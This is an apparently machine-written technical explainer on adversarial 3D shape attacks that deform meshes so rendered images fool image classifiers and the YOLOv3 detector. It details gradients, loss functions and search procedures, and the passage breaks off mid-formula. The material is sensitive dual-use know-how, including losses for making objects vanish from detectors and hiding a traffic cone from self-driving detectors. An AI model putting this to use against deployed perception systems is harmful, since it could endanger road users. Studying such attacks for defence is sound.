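# Adversarial shape changes against image classifiers and detectors that see rendered 3D objects

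## What is attacked: image networks that look at rendered objects

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, to make a neural network give a wrong output. Most research changes the pixels of a photograph, but a smaller body of work changes the shape of a 3D computer model. The attacker bends the model's surface a little, a graphics program renders a picture of it, and an image network processes the picture. When the attack succeeds, the network labels an aeroplane "bicycle", for example, or fails to detect a chair in plain view, although a person would still recognise the object. In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) used this method to attack the classifiers DenseNet and Inception-v3 and the object detector YOLOv3.

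All three are image networks. That is easy to miss, because the phrase "adversarial mesh" suggests a network that takes meshes as input, and none of the three ever receives the 3D shape. The input to DenseNet, for instance, is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each. That makes about 150,000 numbers, and none of them records how far away a point on the object is or what its far side looks like. So the system under attack is a chain of two programs, which Xiao and colleagues write as

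g(R(S; P, L))

where S is the object, P the camera, L the light, R the renderer that draws the picture, and g the network that interprets it.

### The parts of the chain

The object S is a mesh, a surface stored as a list of points in space (vertices) and a list of triangles (faces) that each join three of those points. In *MeshAdv* each triangle also has a single colour, and in the classifier tests all the triangles start with the same colour. An aeroplane in one uniform colour has no markings, so the picture shows only its outline and shading.

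Four numbers describe the camera P: its distance from the object, its angle around the object (azimuth), its height above it (elevation) and its tilt. The light L consists of one or more lamps that shine from a given direction, plus an ambient light that brightens every surface equally. The renderer R turns all this into pixels. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, describe rendering as making a 2D image from a 3D scene by simulating the physics of light. They and Xiao's group both simplify the physics considerably, for example by ignoring light that bounces from one surface to another.

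The last link, g, is either a classifier or a detector. A classifier assigns the whole picture a probability for each category on a fixed list and outputs the most probable one. A detector returns a set of boxes marking where objects are, each with a label for what the object is.

Because the network comes after the renderer, a change to the mesh counts only if it changes the picture. An attacker who dents a panel that the camera cannot see has achieved nothing. Nor can the attacker set pixels one at a time, since a moved vertex tilts every triangle that meets at it, and each of those triangles may cover many pixels. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, who had already put a renderer in front of ordinary image networks, blamed this coupling for the fact that their attacks on the scene succeeded less often than attacks on pixels and needed more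 visible changes. (Some networks do read geometry directly, from a laser scanner's measurements for example. With those the renderer drops out of the chain and the attacker faces a different problem.)

### The three networks

*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, a convolutional network. Such a network is a stack of layers that each slide small filters across the output of earlier layers and record where the filters respond. In a plain stack, each layer takes its input from the layer just before it. DenseNet groups the layers into blocks and feeds each layer the outputs of all the earlier ones in its block, side by side, so a block of five layers has 15 connections instead of five. Later layers can reuse what earlier ones computed, so the network needs fewer parameters. A 201-layer DenseNet with 20 million parameters made about as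 many errors as a 101-layer ResNet, the leading design of the time, with more than 40 million. The networks were trained on the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet 2012 collection, sorted into 1,000 categories. With one guess per held-out ImageNet image, the smallest published DenseNet was wrong 25% of the time and the largest 22%. Xiao and colleagues do not specify which depth they attacked.

Inception-v3, trained on the same ImageNet categories, is a little older. An Inception network runs filters of several sizes over the same input and joins the results, so the designer doesn't have to pick one filter size per layer, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) reduced the computation this requires. For instance, they replaced a 5 × 5 pixel filter with two successive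 3 × 3 filters, which need 18 multiplications instead of 25. The resulting network had fewer than 25 million parameters and an error rate of 21.2% on a single view of each image, which Szegedy and colleagues called a new state of the art.

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues called both classifiers, Inception-v3 and DenseNet, "state of the art", although the Inception-v3 record was three years old. The 2026 textbook covers Inception as history, but both networks are still in use. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 classifiers on rendered 3D models of everyday objects, and included Inception-v3 and three depths of DenseNet among models that are "widely used in computer vision". It also found that modern convolutional networks and transformers (a newer family of designs) react similarly to changes of camera, light and background, and differently from older architectures. A result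 obtained on a design from 2015 or 2016 therefore needs a new test before anyone applies it to a current one.

YOLOv3 is a detector, which Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. COCO has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects in 80 categories, by the count in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025). The network lays a grid of square cells over the picture, and does so at three scales. For a picture of 416 × 416 pixels the grids measure 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells, according to *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of the detector family and its uses in agriculture. For every cell the network proposes three boxes, and each box comes with 85 numbers:

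- four that set its position and size;
- one objectness score, between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the box holds any object at all;
- 80 class scores, one for each COCO category, each of them a separate yes-or-no estimate.

That adds up to 10,647 boxes for one picture. Nearly all of them do not fit any particular object, and the software discards those with low scores and then removes duplicates. Several boxes may fit a chair, so an attacker who wants it to vanish from the output has to lower the scores of all of them, because the detector reports the chair if even one score stays high. But the attacker does not need to make the network produce any particular wrong label.

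YOLOv3, which *MeshAdv* describes as "state-of-the-art", was a fast detector with respectable accuracy, but it was not the most accurate of its time. The usual measure on COCO is average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards correct labels on tightly fitting boxes. Redmon and Farhadi reported 33.0 for YOLOv3 and 40.8 for the best version of RetinaNet, a slower rival, and acknowledged the gap. Under an older rule that accepts looser boxes, YOLOv3 matched a version of RetinaNet that took almost four times as long per picture. YOLOv3 also stayed popular. A second 2024 review titled *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), distinct from the agricultural review with the same main title, still ranked it as the most popular YOLO version. Newer detectors are far more accurate. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report between 40.9 and 57.5 for the different sizes of their own successor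 model, and a comparison in *YOLO26* (2026) lists 59.9 for RF-DETR-XXL, a transformer-based detector.

### The vocabulary of attacks

In *MeshAdv*, Xiao and colleagues slightly shifted the vertices of an aeroplane mesh so that a classifier labelled the rendered image "bicycle". They had first matched the names of their 3D models to ImageNet's category names. Here S is the original mesh, S′ the altered mesh, y the correct label and y′ the chosen wrong label. The attack counts only if the network g classified the original rendering correctly, that is, if g(R(S; P, L)) = y, where R is the renderer, P the camera parameters and L the lighting.

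A targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose beforehand, here "bicycle", so that g(R(S′; P, L)) = y′. An untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than y, such as "boat". The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. If an attacker tries for "bicycle" under 50 combinations of camera and light, gets it in 30, and gets some other wrong label in ten more, the targeted success rate is 60%. Scored as an untargeted attack, the same attempts have a success rate of 80%. Success rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

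White-box and black-box describe how much access the attacker has to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute gradients through the system, which show, for every vertex at once, which small movement would raise the score of "bicycle" and by how much. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't do this. When the target is a network alone, as in the older literature that Zeng and colleagues summarise, a white box is a network whose design and weights the attacker knows. The terms are less clear when the system includes a renderer, because the attacker may lack access to either the renderer or the network. Zeng and colleagues also ran attacks through Blender, a graphics program that supplies no gradients, so they had to move one scene parameter up and down, render both versions and compare the network's outputs. Xiao and colleagues use "black-box" for a test in which the attacker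 lacks gradients through the final renderer and does not know its camera and light settings, but still has full access to the network, which makes the attack much easier than one on a completely unknown system.

An adversarial shape transfers if the attack still succeeds under conditions it was not optimised for. The attacker may have optimised S′ for one camera P, one light L, one renderer R and one network g, but any of these terms in the formula can change. For example, the shape transfers if the aeroplane is still classified as a "bicycle" when it is filmed from the left, lit from another position, rendered by a different program or shown to a different classifier. A physical object has to work under several of these changes at once, since a real camera and real daylight replace the renderer.

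### From altered pixels to altered shapes

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast method for finding such changes in 2014. Both methods assumed that the attacker could edit the image file directly. Liu and colleagues recount how researchers extended these attacks to physical objects between 2016 and 2018. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed the prints, Athalye and colleagues covered a turtle and a baseball with patterns that misled a classifier from many angles, and Eykholt and colleagues altered the surfaces of physical objects. None of these attacks changed an object's shape. Three other studies altered the 3D scene from which the image is rendered. Zeng and colleagues (2017) changed surface directions, lighting and material,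 but they adjusted the surface direction separately at each pixel of a fixed view. Xiao and colleagues criticise this because the result need not correspond to any plausible solid object. Liu and colleagues (2018) moved the vertices of a mesh and, in other tests, changed the light. Xiao and colleagues (2018) also moved vertices, aiming for specific wrong labels in their tests on classifiers, and attacked a detector as well.

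Xiao and colleagues claim that for "any fixed rendering conditions", slight changes to the shape and texture of 3D objects can "consistently" trick all three networks. They tested shape and texture separately, so the claim about shape can be judged on its own. "Fixed" means that the attacker optimises the mesh for one known camera and light, and the attack is then tested with the same camera and light. "Any" is broader than the experiments on the classifiers. The researchers drew cameras and lights at random and kept only the settings under which both classifiers named the unaltered mesh correctly. Each later error can therefore be attributed to the alteration, but the results leave out every setting in which either classifier was already wrong. The amount of evidence for "consistently" also differs greatly between the networks. DenseNet and Inception-v3 were fooled at rates near 100% over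 about 500 renderings, while YOLOv3 was tested on only a few scenes that the researchers composed themselves.

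## How moving a vertex changes the image

Moving a vertex changes the image through the triangles that meet there. The triangles tilt, which makes them look lighter or darker. Their edges also shift on the screen, so a pixel near an edge may now show a different triangle or the background. The effect of the tilt can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic, and its gradient is exact. The effect of the shifting edges is much harder to capture in a gradient, and the two main studies of shape attacks either approximate it or leave it out.

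### From three points to a grey level

In the supplement to *MeshAdv*, Xiao and colleagues describe their renderer as a chain of small calculations. For a face with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, the renderer first computes the face normal n, the direction in which the face points:

n = (v₁ − v₂) × (v₂ − v₃) / ‖(v₁ − v₂) × (v₂ − v₃)‖

The two brackets are two edges of the triangle, written as vectors. Their cross product is perpendicular to both edges, and so to the face. Dividing it by its length gives a vector of length 1.

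Next comes the brightness s of the face:

s = a + Σ bₖ · max(lₖ · n, 0)

Here a is the ambient light, bₖ is the colour and strength of lamp k, and lₖ is an arrow of length 1 that points towards that lamp. The product lₖ · n is the cosine of the angle between the normal and the lamp's direction. It equals 1 for a face that points straight at the lamp, about 0.71 at 45 degrees, and 0 at 90 degrees, when the light is parallel to the surface. Past 90 degrees the cosine is negative and the "max" replaces it with 0, so a face turned away from every lamp gets only ambient light.

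The renderer then multiplies s by the red, green and blue values of the face's own colour. Finally, it projects the triangles onto the camera's image plane, gives each pixel the colour of the nearest triangle that covers it, and clamps all values to between 0 and 1.

For the classifier tests, Xiao and colleagues scaled every mesh to the range −1 to 1 and lit it with one lamp plus ambient light. They placed the lamp within 60 degrees of the viewing direction, so a mesh face pointing straight at the camera always gets some of its light.

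The brightness formula uses only the lamps and the normal of one face. A bump on an aeroplane's fuselage therefore casts no shadow, and no light bounces between surfaces. The renderer also treats every surface as perfectly matte, reflecting light evenly in all directions with no highlights. Liu and colleagues make the same simplifications, but instead of a lamp they use 49 coefficients for each colour to describe the light arriving from the whole surroundings.

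Tilting a face doesn't change the ambient term a, so if an object is lit only by ambient light, a shape attacker can't change the brightness of its visible faces by tilting them.

### Backwards from the network to the vertex

To choose a direction for each vertex, the attacker runs this chain in reverse. It starts from a loss C, a number that falls as the network's output approaches what the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues write one step of the attack as

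V ← V − γ · (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂N) · (∂N/∂V)

where V stands for the vertex positions, I for the image, N for the face normals and γ for the size of the step. The first factor comes from the network. It gives, for each pixel value, how much the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The second factor comes from the brightness formula and gives the change in each pixel when a normal turns. The third gives the turn of each normal when a corner moves. The program adds up the contributions of all the pixels that a face covers, and then those of all the faces that meet at a vertex.

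The product is zero if any factor is zero, so hidden faces contribute nothing. The shading of a face turned away from every lamp also contributes nothing, because its brightness is constant.

For the third factor, Liu and colleagues give a compact formula:

∂n/∂v = h nᵀ / ‖h‖²

Here v is one corner of the face, and h is the shortest arrow from the opposite edge to that corner, so its length ‖h‖ is the height of the triangle. The factor nᵀ keeps only the movement along the normal, so sliding a corner within the triangle's plane does not tilt the triangle. Lifting the corner out of the plane by a small distance d tilts it by about d/‖h‖ radians. Because h points toward the corner, the formula needs a minus sign: the normal leans away from a corner that rises. Lifting the corner nearest the lamp therefore turns the face away from the light and darkens it.

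### A worked example

*MeshAdv* uses a mesh that spans −1 to 1. If a white triangle on such a mesh is 0.02 high and the attacker lifts one corner by 0.0007, the triangle tilts by 0.0007/0.02 = 0.035 radians, or 2 degrees. On an object one metre long, the triangle would be one centimetre high and the corner would move about a third of a millimetre.

Suppose the ambient light is 0.3 and the lamp 0.7, and the face starts at 45 degrees to the lamp and tilts 2 degrees directly away from it. Its brightness falls from 0.3 + 0.7 × cos 45° = 0.795 to 0.3 + 0.7 × cos 47° = 0.777. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, that is a drop from about 202.7 to 198.2, or 4.5 grey levels.

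A face that points straight at the lamp barely changes in brightness under the same tilt. The cosine of 2 degrees is 0.9994, so the brightness falls by about 0.0004, or 0.1 of a grey level. The change is roughly the lamp's strength times the tilt times the sine of the angle to the lamp. The change is largest where the light almost grazes the surface, at about 6 grey levels in this example. A face that tips sideways, neither towards the lamp nor away from it, also hardly changes in brightness.

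| Height of triangle | Displacement of corner | Tilt | Change at 45° to the lamp | Change when facing the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0007 | 2° | 4.5 grey levels | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0007 | 0.2° | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 2° | 4.5 | 0.1 |

A triangle ten times as high needs ten times the displacement for the same tilt. A finely divided mesh is therefore easier to attack when the attacker has to keep displacements small. Before their attacks, Xiao and colleagues resampled their models to raise the density of triangles, and Liu and colleagues increased the number of vertices to more than 10,000 to give the attack more points to move. A sphere with 10,000 vertices that spans −1 to 1 on each axis has triangles about 0.033 high. Most objects of that size have less surface area than a sphere, so with the same number of vertices their triangles would be smaller, which makes the height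 of 0.02 in the example realistic.

Dividing a mesh more finely reduces how far vertices must move to make some changes in brightness, but not others. Suppose the object spans 200 pixels. A triangle with a height of 0.02 is then two pixels high, and the attacker can set its brightness almost independently of its surroundings by lifting one corner and lowering the next. This creates a faint ripple in the surface and a fine pattern of lighter and darker spots in the picture. To darken a flat patch 20 pixels wide evenly, the attacker has to tilt the whole patch, which raises its far end by 0.007 however many triangles it contains. Dividing the mesh further stops helping once the triangles are smaller than a pixel, since each pixel shows only one of them. By this arithmetic, attacks on a coarse version of a mesh should need larger displacements or fail more often, which an experimenter could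 check by attacking the same object at several mesh densities.

### Pixels that jump at the outline

So far each pixel has shown the same triangle and only changed in brightness, but at the object's outline a pixel can switch from one surface to another. Suppose the edge of a white wing moves slowly towards a black pixel. The pixel stays black until the edge passes its centre, then abruptly turns white. The gradient of the pixel's colour with respect to the edge's position is zero before and after the jump, so an attacker who follows gradients can't tell from them that moving the edge further would change the picture.

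*Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) proposed a way around this, and Xiao and colleagues used its renderer. The image keeps its hard edges, but the renderer replaces the jump in colour with a ramp in the backward calculation. If a vertex has to move a distance δx before the edge reaches the centre of a pixel, and the pixel's colour would then change by δI, the renderer uses the gradient δI/δx over that whole distance. It does so only where the colour change would reduce the loss, and it sets the gradient to zero if another surface hides the point where the edge would arrive.

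The ramp shows where a larger movement would help the attacker, but it can be badly wrong about small movements. In the worked example, one unit of length covers 100 pixels, so a displacement of 0.0007 moves an edge by at most 0.07 pixels. For a black pixel four pixels away from a wing with a brightness of 0.8, the ramp has a slope of 0.2 per pixel and predicts that the pixel will brighten by 3.6 grey levels, but its brightness does not change. The predicted effect is nearly as large as the real change in shading on a face at 45 degrees, so the approximate gradient can move vertices in directions that achieve nothing. This error cannot make a failed attack look successful, because the network always receives the ordinary hard-edged picture.

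Liu and colleagues criticise this approximation for adding errors. Their renderer leaves out changes of visibility because, they argue, these do not matter for infinitely small movements. That is correct for a renderer that samples only the centre of each pixel, since a tiny movement almost never carries an edge across a centre. But a camera averages the light over the whole area of a pixel. If an outline moves by 0.07 pixels against a black background, the pixel it crosses changes by about 7% of the contrast, or 14 grey levels in the example, which is three times the change from shading.

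An object's outline covers far fewer pixels than its surface. A disc 200 pixels wide covers about 31,000 pixels, of which only about 630 lie along the rim. An attack that uses only shading gradients can therefore still affect most of the object. The attacks of Liu and colleagues succeeded without outline gradients, which they list as future work.

### How later renderers treat the outline

Some later renderers make the picture itself change smoothly. In *Soft Rasterizer* (2019), a triangle also contributes to pixels outside its edges, with a weight that decreases with distance. Gradients then reach triangles hidden behind others. They also reach a triangle's depth, which the Neural Mesh Renderer's outline gradient cannot adjust, although in *MeshAdv* depth still receives a gradient through the normals. Kato, Beker and colleagues point out in *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) that this smoothing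 blurs the image. They also report that the Neural Mesh Renderer's developers later replaced its long-range ramps with gradients from neighbouring pixels, which take less computation.

A renderer called nvdiffrast softens only the outline. *DiffCSG* (2024) explains that it blends each pixel crossed by a silhouette edge with its neighbour, in proportion to the area covered. This still misses triangles so small that they contain no pixel centre, according to Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Rasterized Edge Gradients*. Their own method leaves the picture untouched and assumes that every edge runs exactly along the border between two pixels, A and B. The gradient for the position p of that edge is then

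∂C/∂p = ½ · (∂C/∂A + ∂C/∂B) · (A − B)

so an edge matters in proportion to the contrast across it.

Pidhorskyi and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring outlines, though for a different task. They reconstructed eight objects from pictures, starting from a rough mesh. When they left out the outline gradients, the match with the true pictures was about 5 to 13 decibels worse, and some reconstructions failed completely. The loss in an adversarial attack is probably much smaller, because the attacker starts with a finished object and wants to keep its outline in place, while a reconstruction starts with the wrong outline and has to move it a long way.

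Renderers that simulate light more fully have the same difficulty with every shadow and reflection. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering*, describe the standard solution, which splits the gradient into an interior part for smooth changes in brightness and a boundary part for the movement of edges. *Many-Worlds Inverse Rendering* (2024) notes that automatic differentiation of a rendering program computes only the interior part, so the resulting gradients are wrong. Some methods recover the boundary part by sampling points along the edges, often with complicated data structures. Others spread it over the neighbouring area, which usually makes the gradients much noisier, according to *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* (2024).

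On a mesh, these jumps can occur at any edge between triangles. They are limited to the silhouette only if the shading is smooth from one triangle to the next. In both attack studies, each triangle has a single brightness, so there are small jumps all over the surface. In the worked example, a neighbouring triangle that kept its old tilt would differ from the tilted one by only 4.5 grey levels, compared with about 200 at an outline against a black background.

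Boundary sampling is now routine. *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) uses Mitsuba 3, the current version of a photorealistic renderer. It takes 32 samples per pixel for the smooth part of the gradient, eight for edges that the camera sees directly, and eight for edges that matter only through indirect light. It still clips the largest 1% of the vertex gradients before each step. For the fast, opaque triangles used in games, *DiffSoup* (2026) calls gradients at silhouettes and hidden surfaces "challenging".

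Research on attacks has made limited use of these advances. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 28 works on attacks through differentiable renderers and related topics, and counts 15 that change textures but only seven that change geometry. The update rule it gives for attacks on meshes is Liu's, which has no term for the outline. Hull and colleagues explain the preference for textures by noting that the first attacks altered flat images. It is also simpler to differentiate an image with respect to texture, because repainting a surface moves no edges. More recent work has concentrated on realistic surroundings. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects a differentiable renderer to a photorealistic simulator so that an attacker can optimise an object within a complete scene.

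### Where the displacement concentrates

After attacking Inception-v3, Xiao and colleagues coloured each mesh by how far its vertices had moved and showed it from two camera positions, the one used in the attack and a standard one used for all objects. The vertices that moved furthest were in strongly curved regions close to the camera, such as edges. In a close-up of the tail fin of an aeroplane that the classifier labelled "bicycle", neighbouring vertices move in similar directions because the Laplacian loss penalises changes of shape that aren't smooth.

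Xiao and colleagues call the strongly curved regions "more vulnerable" and suggest that this is because moving a vertex there changes the normals considerably, which changes the shading and so the pixels. The worked example supports the link from normals to pixels, but not the claim that normals change more in curved regions. A triangle's tilt is d/h, which does not depend on curvature. A vertex in the middle of a flat wing and a vertex on the rim of an engine tilt their triangles equally if the triangles have the same height. Xiao and colleagues resampled uniformly, so triangles in curved regions should not have been much smaller than elsewhere.

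The angle to the lamp is a better explanation. All the faces of a flat panel are at the same angle, and if the panel points at the lamp, a 2-degree tilt changes its brightness by only 0.1 of a grey level. Around a sharp bend the faces point in many directions, and the same tilt almost always changes some of them by 4 or 5 levels. Vertices at a bend also tilt faces more easily. A vertex on a flat panel tilts its triangles only if it moves in or out, whereas at a bend nearly any movement is partly along the normal of some face. But a flat panel lit from the side would be just as sensitive as a curved region, so on this account curvature is only a proxy for the angle of the light.

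Sharp edges also often form the object's outline, where the contrast is greatest and the Neural Mesh Renderer uses approximate gradients. The ramp described above may cause some of the displacement at these edges, and a different renderer might distribute the displacement differently.

The concentration near the camera occurs because nearby parts cover more pixels, so each vertex there affects more of the picture. Hidden faces have no shading gradient, and the vertices on the far side move mainly because the Laplacian loss ties them to their neighbours.

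The heatmaps show where the optimiser moved the surface, which may differ from where the network is most easily misled. The evidence for a link to curvature is a visual comparison, with one example showing displacement next to curvature. A more direct test would run the attack twice, moving only the flat regions the first time and only the curved regions the second. If the first attack needed much larger displacements than the second under many directions of light, curvature itself would matter.

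## How an adversarial shape is found

The gradient gives a direction for every vertex, but an attacker who only followed it could crumple the aeroplane until nobody recognised it. Xiao and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = adversarial loss + λ × perceptual loss

The adversarial loss falls as the network's output approaches the attacker's goal. The perceptual loss rises as the change to the mesh gets rougher. The weight λ sets how much roughness the attacker accepts to get closer to the goal.

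### The adversarial loss

Against a classifier, the goal is a chosen label such as "bicycle". If p is the probability that the network assigns to "bicycle", and pⱼ the probability it assigns to any other category j, the cross-entropy loss is

adversarial loss = −log p − Σ log(1 − pⱼ)

The first term is 4.6 when p is 0.01, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The second term most strongly lowers the score of the highest-scoring competing label, which at the start is the correct one. The loss keeps falling even after "bicycle" becomes the top label, so the optimiser keeps making the shape rougher to increase confidence until the rise in perceptual loss outweighs the gain.

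The formula in *MeshAdv* lacks the minus sign. It is y′ log(g(I′)) + (1 − y′) log(1 − g(I′)), where I′ is the rendering of the altered mesh and y′ is 1 for the target category and 0 for all others. Minimising that expression would push the probability of "bicycle" towards zero. The CVPR version has the same formula. The error is almost certainly in the text and not the program, since the attacks produced the chosen label nearly every time.

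Liu and colleagues use a loss function that works for both targeted and untargeted attacks. They subtract the cross-entropy of a label they want to suppress, which is the correct label in their tests, and add the cross-entropy of a label they want to promote. Leaving out the term for the promoted label makes the attack untargeted. The loss has no smoothness term.

Against YOLOv3, Xiao and colleagues use a disappearance loss that they took from Eykholt and colleagues:

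adversarial loss = max H(z, b), over all grid cells z and boxes b

H(z, b) is the probability of the victim's label, say "chair", for box b in cell z. The formula is correct as printed, because minimising it pushes down the largest of these probabilities. Suppose three boxes fit the chair, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. At first the gradient comes only from the box at 0.9. Once that box drops below 0.8, the gradient comes from the second box, and so on. When the maximum falls below the detector's reporting threshold, the detector no longer reports the chair.

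The formula doesn't tie the label to the altered mesh, so an attacker can deform one object to hide another. The maximum covers every box in the picture, so an attacker who wants to hide one chair among several would have to restrict it to the boxes around that chair.

### The Laplacian loss

When they alter texture, Xiao and colleagues use a perceptual loss that compares neighbouring pixels. For shape they compare the displacements of neighbouring vertices instead, because moving vertices can cause "unwanted mesh topology change". The list of triangles never changes during the attack, so they presumably mean triangles that fold over or cut through each other. With Δvᵢ for the displacement of vertex i, the loss is

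Σᵢ Σ_q ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

where q runs over the vertices that share an edge with i. Each edge enters the sum twice, once from each end. Only changes count, so a sharp edge that the aeroplane already had costs nothing.

If the whole object shifts, every vertex has the same displacement, so the differences are all zero and the loss is zero however far the object moves. The same is true of any piece that no triangle connects to the rest, so an engine modeled as a separate piece can drift away from the wing without adding to the loss.

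If a single vertex with six neighbours moves by d and the other vertices stay fixed, the loss is 12d². The vertex contributes six terms of d², and each of its neighbours contributes one more.

A smooth bulge adds very little loss for the number of vertices it moves. Lifting one vertex of a flat patch of equilateral triangles by d, with the displacement declining evenly to zero over ten rings of neighbours, moves 271 vertices. Vertices in adjacent rings differ by only d/10, so each of the 600 edges between rings adds 2 × (d/10)² to the loss. The total is 12d², the same as for lifting the one vertex alone. A bulge of the same height but twice the width would also have a loss of 12d². If each of the 271 vertices kept the size of its displacement but moved in or out at random, the expected loss would be 606d², about 50 times as much.

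On a flat mesh like this one, with vertices moving only in and out, the loss equals 2h² times the sum of the squared tilts of all the triangles, where h is the height of a triangle and the tilts are in radians. (The single vertex tilts six triangles by d/h each, which gives 12d² again.) So the loss penalises the same tilts that the attacker needs to change the brightness of the faces.

The Laplacian loss therefore measures roughness and is a poor measure of size. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless report it as the "distance" of their shape attacks, for example 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ on average for DenseNet. It is a sum of squared lengths, so doubling every displacement quadruples it. It cannot be compared with a pixel norm, which measures the size of a change in brightness, such as the largest change in any one pixel. It also cannot be compared with the texture distances in the same table. The texture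 distance for DenseNet is 1.1 × 10⁻², about 60 times as large, but it is a root-mean-square change of colour.

The texture formula divides by the number of faces, but the shape formula has no division in either version of the paper. The meaning of the reported numbers depends heavily on whether the program also left out the division. If 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ is the plain sum for a mesh with 10,000 vertices and 20,000 triangles, each 0.02 high, the typical tilt is about 0.2 degrees. With the lamp from the earlier worked example, that tilt changes a face at 45 degrees to the light by at most 0.4 of a grey level. Even if the whole change were confined to 1,000 triangles, they would tilt by about 0.9 degrees and change by two grey levels.

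If the program instead divided by the number of vertices, the typical tilt would be close to 20 degrees and the change more than 40 grey levels. Such a surface would look crumpled. Xiao and colleagues describe the changes as "barely noticeable", which fits the plain sum much better. But a plain sum also depends on how many vertices a mesh has, so distances for different objects aren't strictly comparable.

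### The search

The attack starts from the original mesh and runs as follows:

1. Render the mesh with the chosen camera and light.
2. Feed the picture to the network and compute the total loss.
3. Backpropagate through the network and the renderer to get a gradient for each vertex, and add the gradient of the Laplacian loss, which depends only on the vertex positions.
4. Move all the vertices one step with the optimiser Adam, then return to step 1. One round has 1,000 such iterations.
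5. Adjust λ by binary search and run another round, for five rounds in total.

An attack on one picture therefore takes 5,000 iterations. To make a shape that works from several viewpoints, the attacker optimises over several renderings at once.

Adam divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient, so coordinates with small gradients can take steps about as large as those with big gradients. On the far side of the object, where only the Laplacian loss acts on the vertices, a small gradient can therefore produce a full-sized step. Some of the movement there may come from this rescaling and have little to do with the network.

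Liu and colleagues use plain gradient descent and normally need fewer than ten iterations, which take a few seconds. They do not search for the smoothest shape that works, so their iteration count isn't directly comparable with that of a method that does.

Xiao and colleagues give the number of search rounds for λ but not the rule for updating it. The natural rule is to raise λ after a success, to get a smoother shape, and lower it after a failure. Halving the range each round narrows it to 1/32 of its starting width after five rounds.

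When an attack fails, this kind of search can allow a rougher surface in the next round, with no fixed limit on roughness. A success rate near 100% therefore shows that an adversarial shape almost always exists at some level of roughness. Readers have to judge how slight the change is from the distances and the pictures.

The weight on the penalty for visible change can instead be fixed in advance. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried weights of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for TT3D, their method of altering texture and shape together. Higher weights kept the altered objects closer to the originals but made the attacks succeed less often. They settled on 1,000 for all objects, so their success rates are for that weight.

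### A cap on each vertex

Liu and colleagues limit the size of the change directly. When they compared adversarial shapes with random ones, they let no vertex move more than 0.002 along any axis. On a model scaled like those in *MeshAdv*, that is a thousandth of its length. This makes the random changes a fair control, because they have the same limit as the adversarial ones.

The cap and the Laplacian loss permit nearly opposite kinds of change. Here is how they rate six alterations of a mesh with 10,000 vertices and triangles 0.02 high, using the plain sum for the loss:

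| Change to the mesh | Laplacian loss | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole object shifted by 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Whole object enlarged by 1% | 0.0032 | 0.01 |
| One vertex lifted by 0.002 | 0.000048 | 0.002 |
| Smooth bulge 0.002 high, 271 vertices | 0.000048 | 0.002 |
| Same 271 displacements, in or out at random | 0.0024 | 0.002 |
| Every vertex moved 0.002 in or out at random | 0.48 | 0.002 |

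The cap excludes the first two changes, although hardly anyone would notice that an object was 1% larger. It allows the other four equally. In the last one, a corner of a triangle can rise by 0.002 while the opposite edge sinks by 0.002. This tilts the triangle by 11 degrees, which changes the shade of a face at 45 degrees to the lamp by up to 27 grey levels. Even a very small cap on distance can therefore allow a visibly rough surface if the mesh is fine enough.

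The Laplacian loss is more than 2,000 times higher for the random roughness in the last row than for the average attack on DenseNet. But it is also almost 18 times higher for the 1% enlargement than for that attack, and it is zero for a shift all the way across the picture. Neither measure reliably reflects what a person would notice. An attacker could use both at once, which would exclude large shifts as well as fine ripples.

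### A normal map in place of a mesh

The surface directions that Zeng and colleagues adjusted pixel by pixel form a normal map, which takes the place of the mesh.

A normal map permits shading that no solid object could produce, because it stores a direction at each pixel, which takes two independent numbers, whereas the height of a surface takes only one. Most possible normal maps therefore don't match any surface. For example, the normals around a ring of pixels could all indicate a slope that climbs clockwise. Someone walking once around the ring would go uphill all the way and still arrive back at the starting point, which is impossible on a real surface. A mesh can't have this problem, because its normals are computed from the positions of its vertices.

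A normal map also excludes some changes that a mesh allows. Editing it cannot move the object's outline or bring one part in front of another, and the map has no far side for a second camera to view. An attack on normals can therefore overstate what shading could do on a real object, and it omits the effect of changing the outline.

### A few deformation parameters

An attacker can also give up control of single vertices and choose among a few deformations of the whole object. A recent example is the work of Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, who try to hide a traffic cone from the 3D detectors of self-driving cars. They represent the cone as a collection of small flat discs and move the centre of each disc along the local surface normal:

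new centre = old centre + a · ωᵢ · nᵢ

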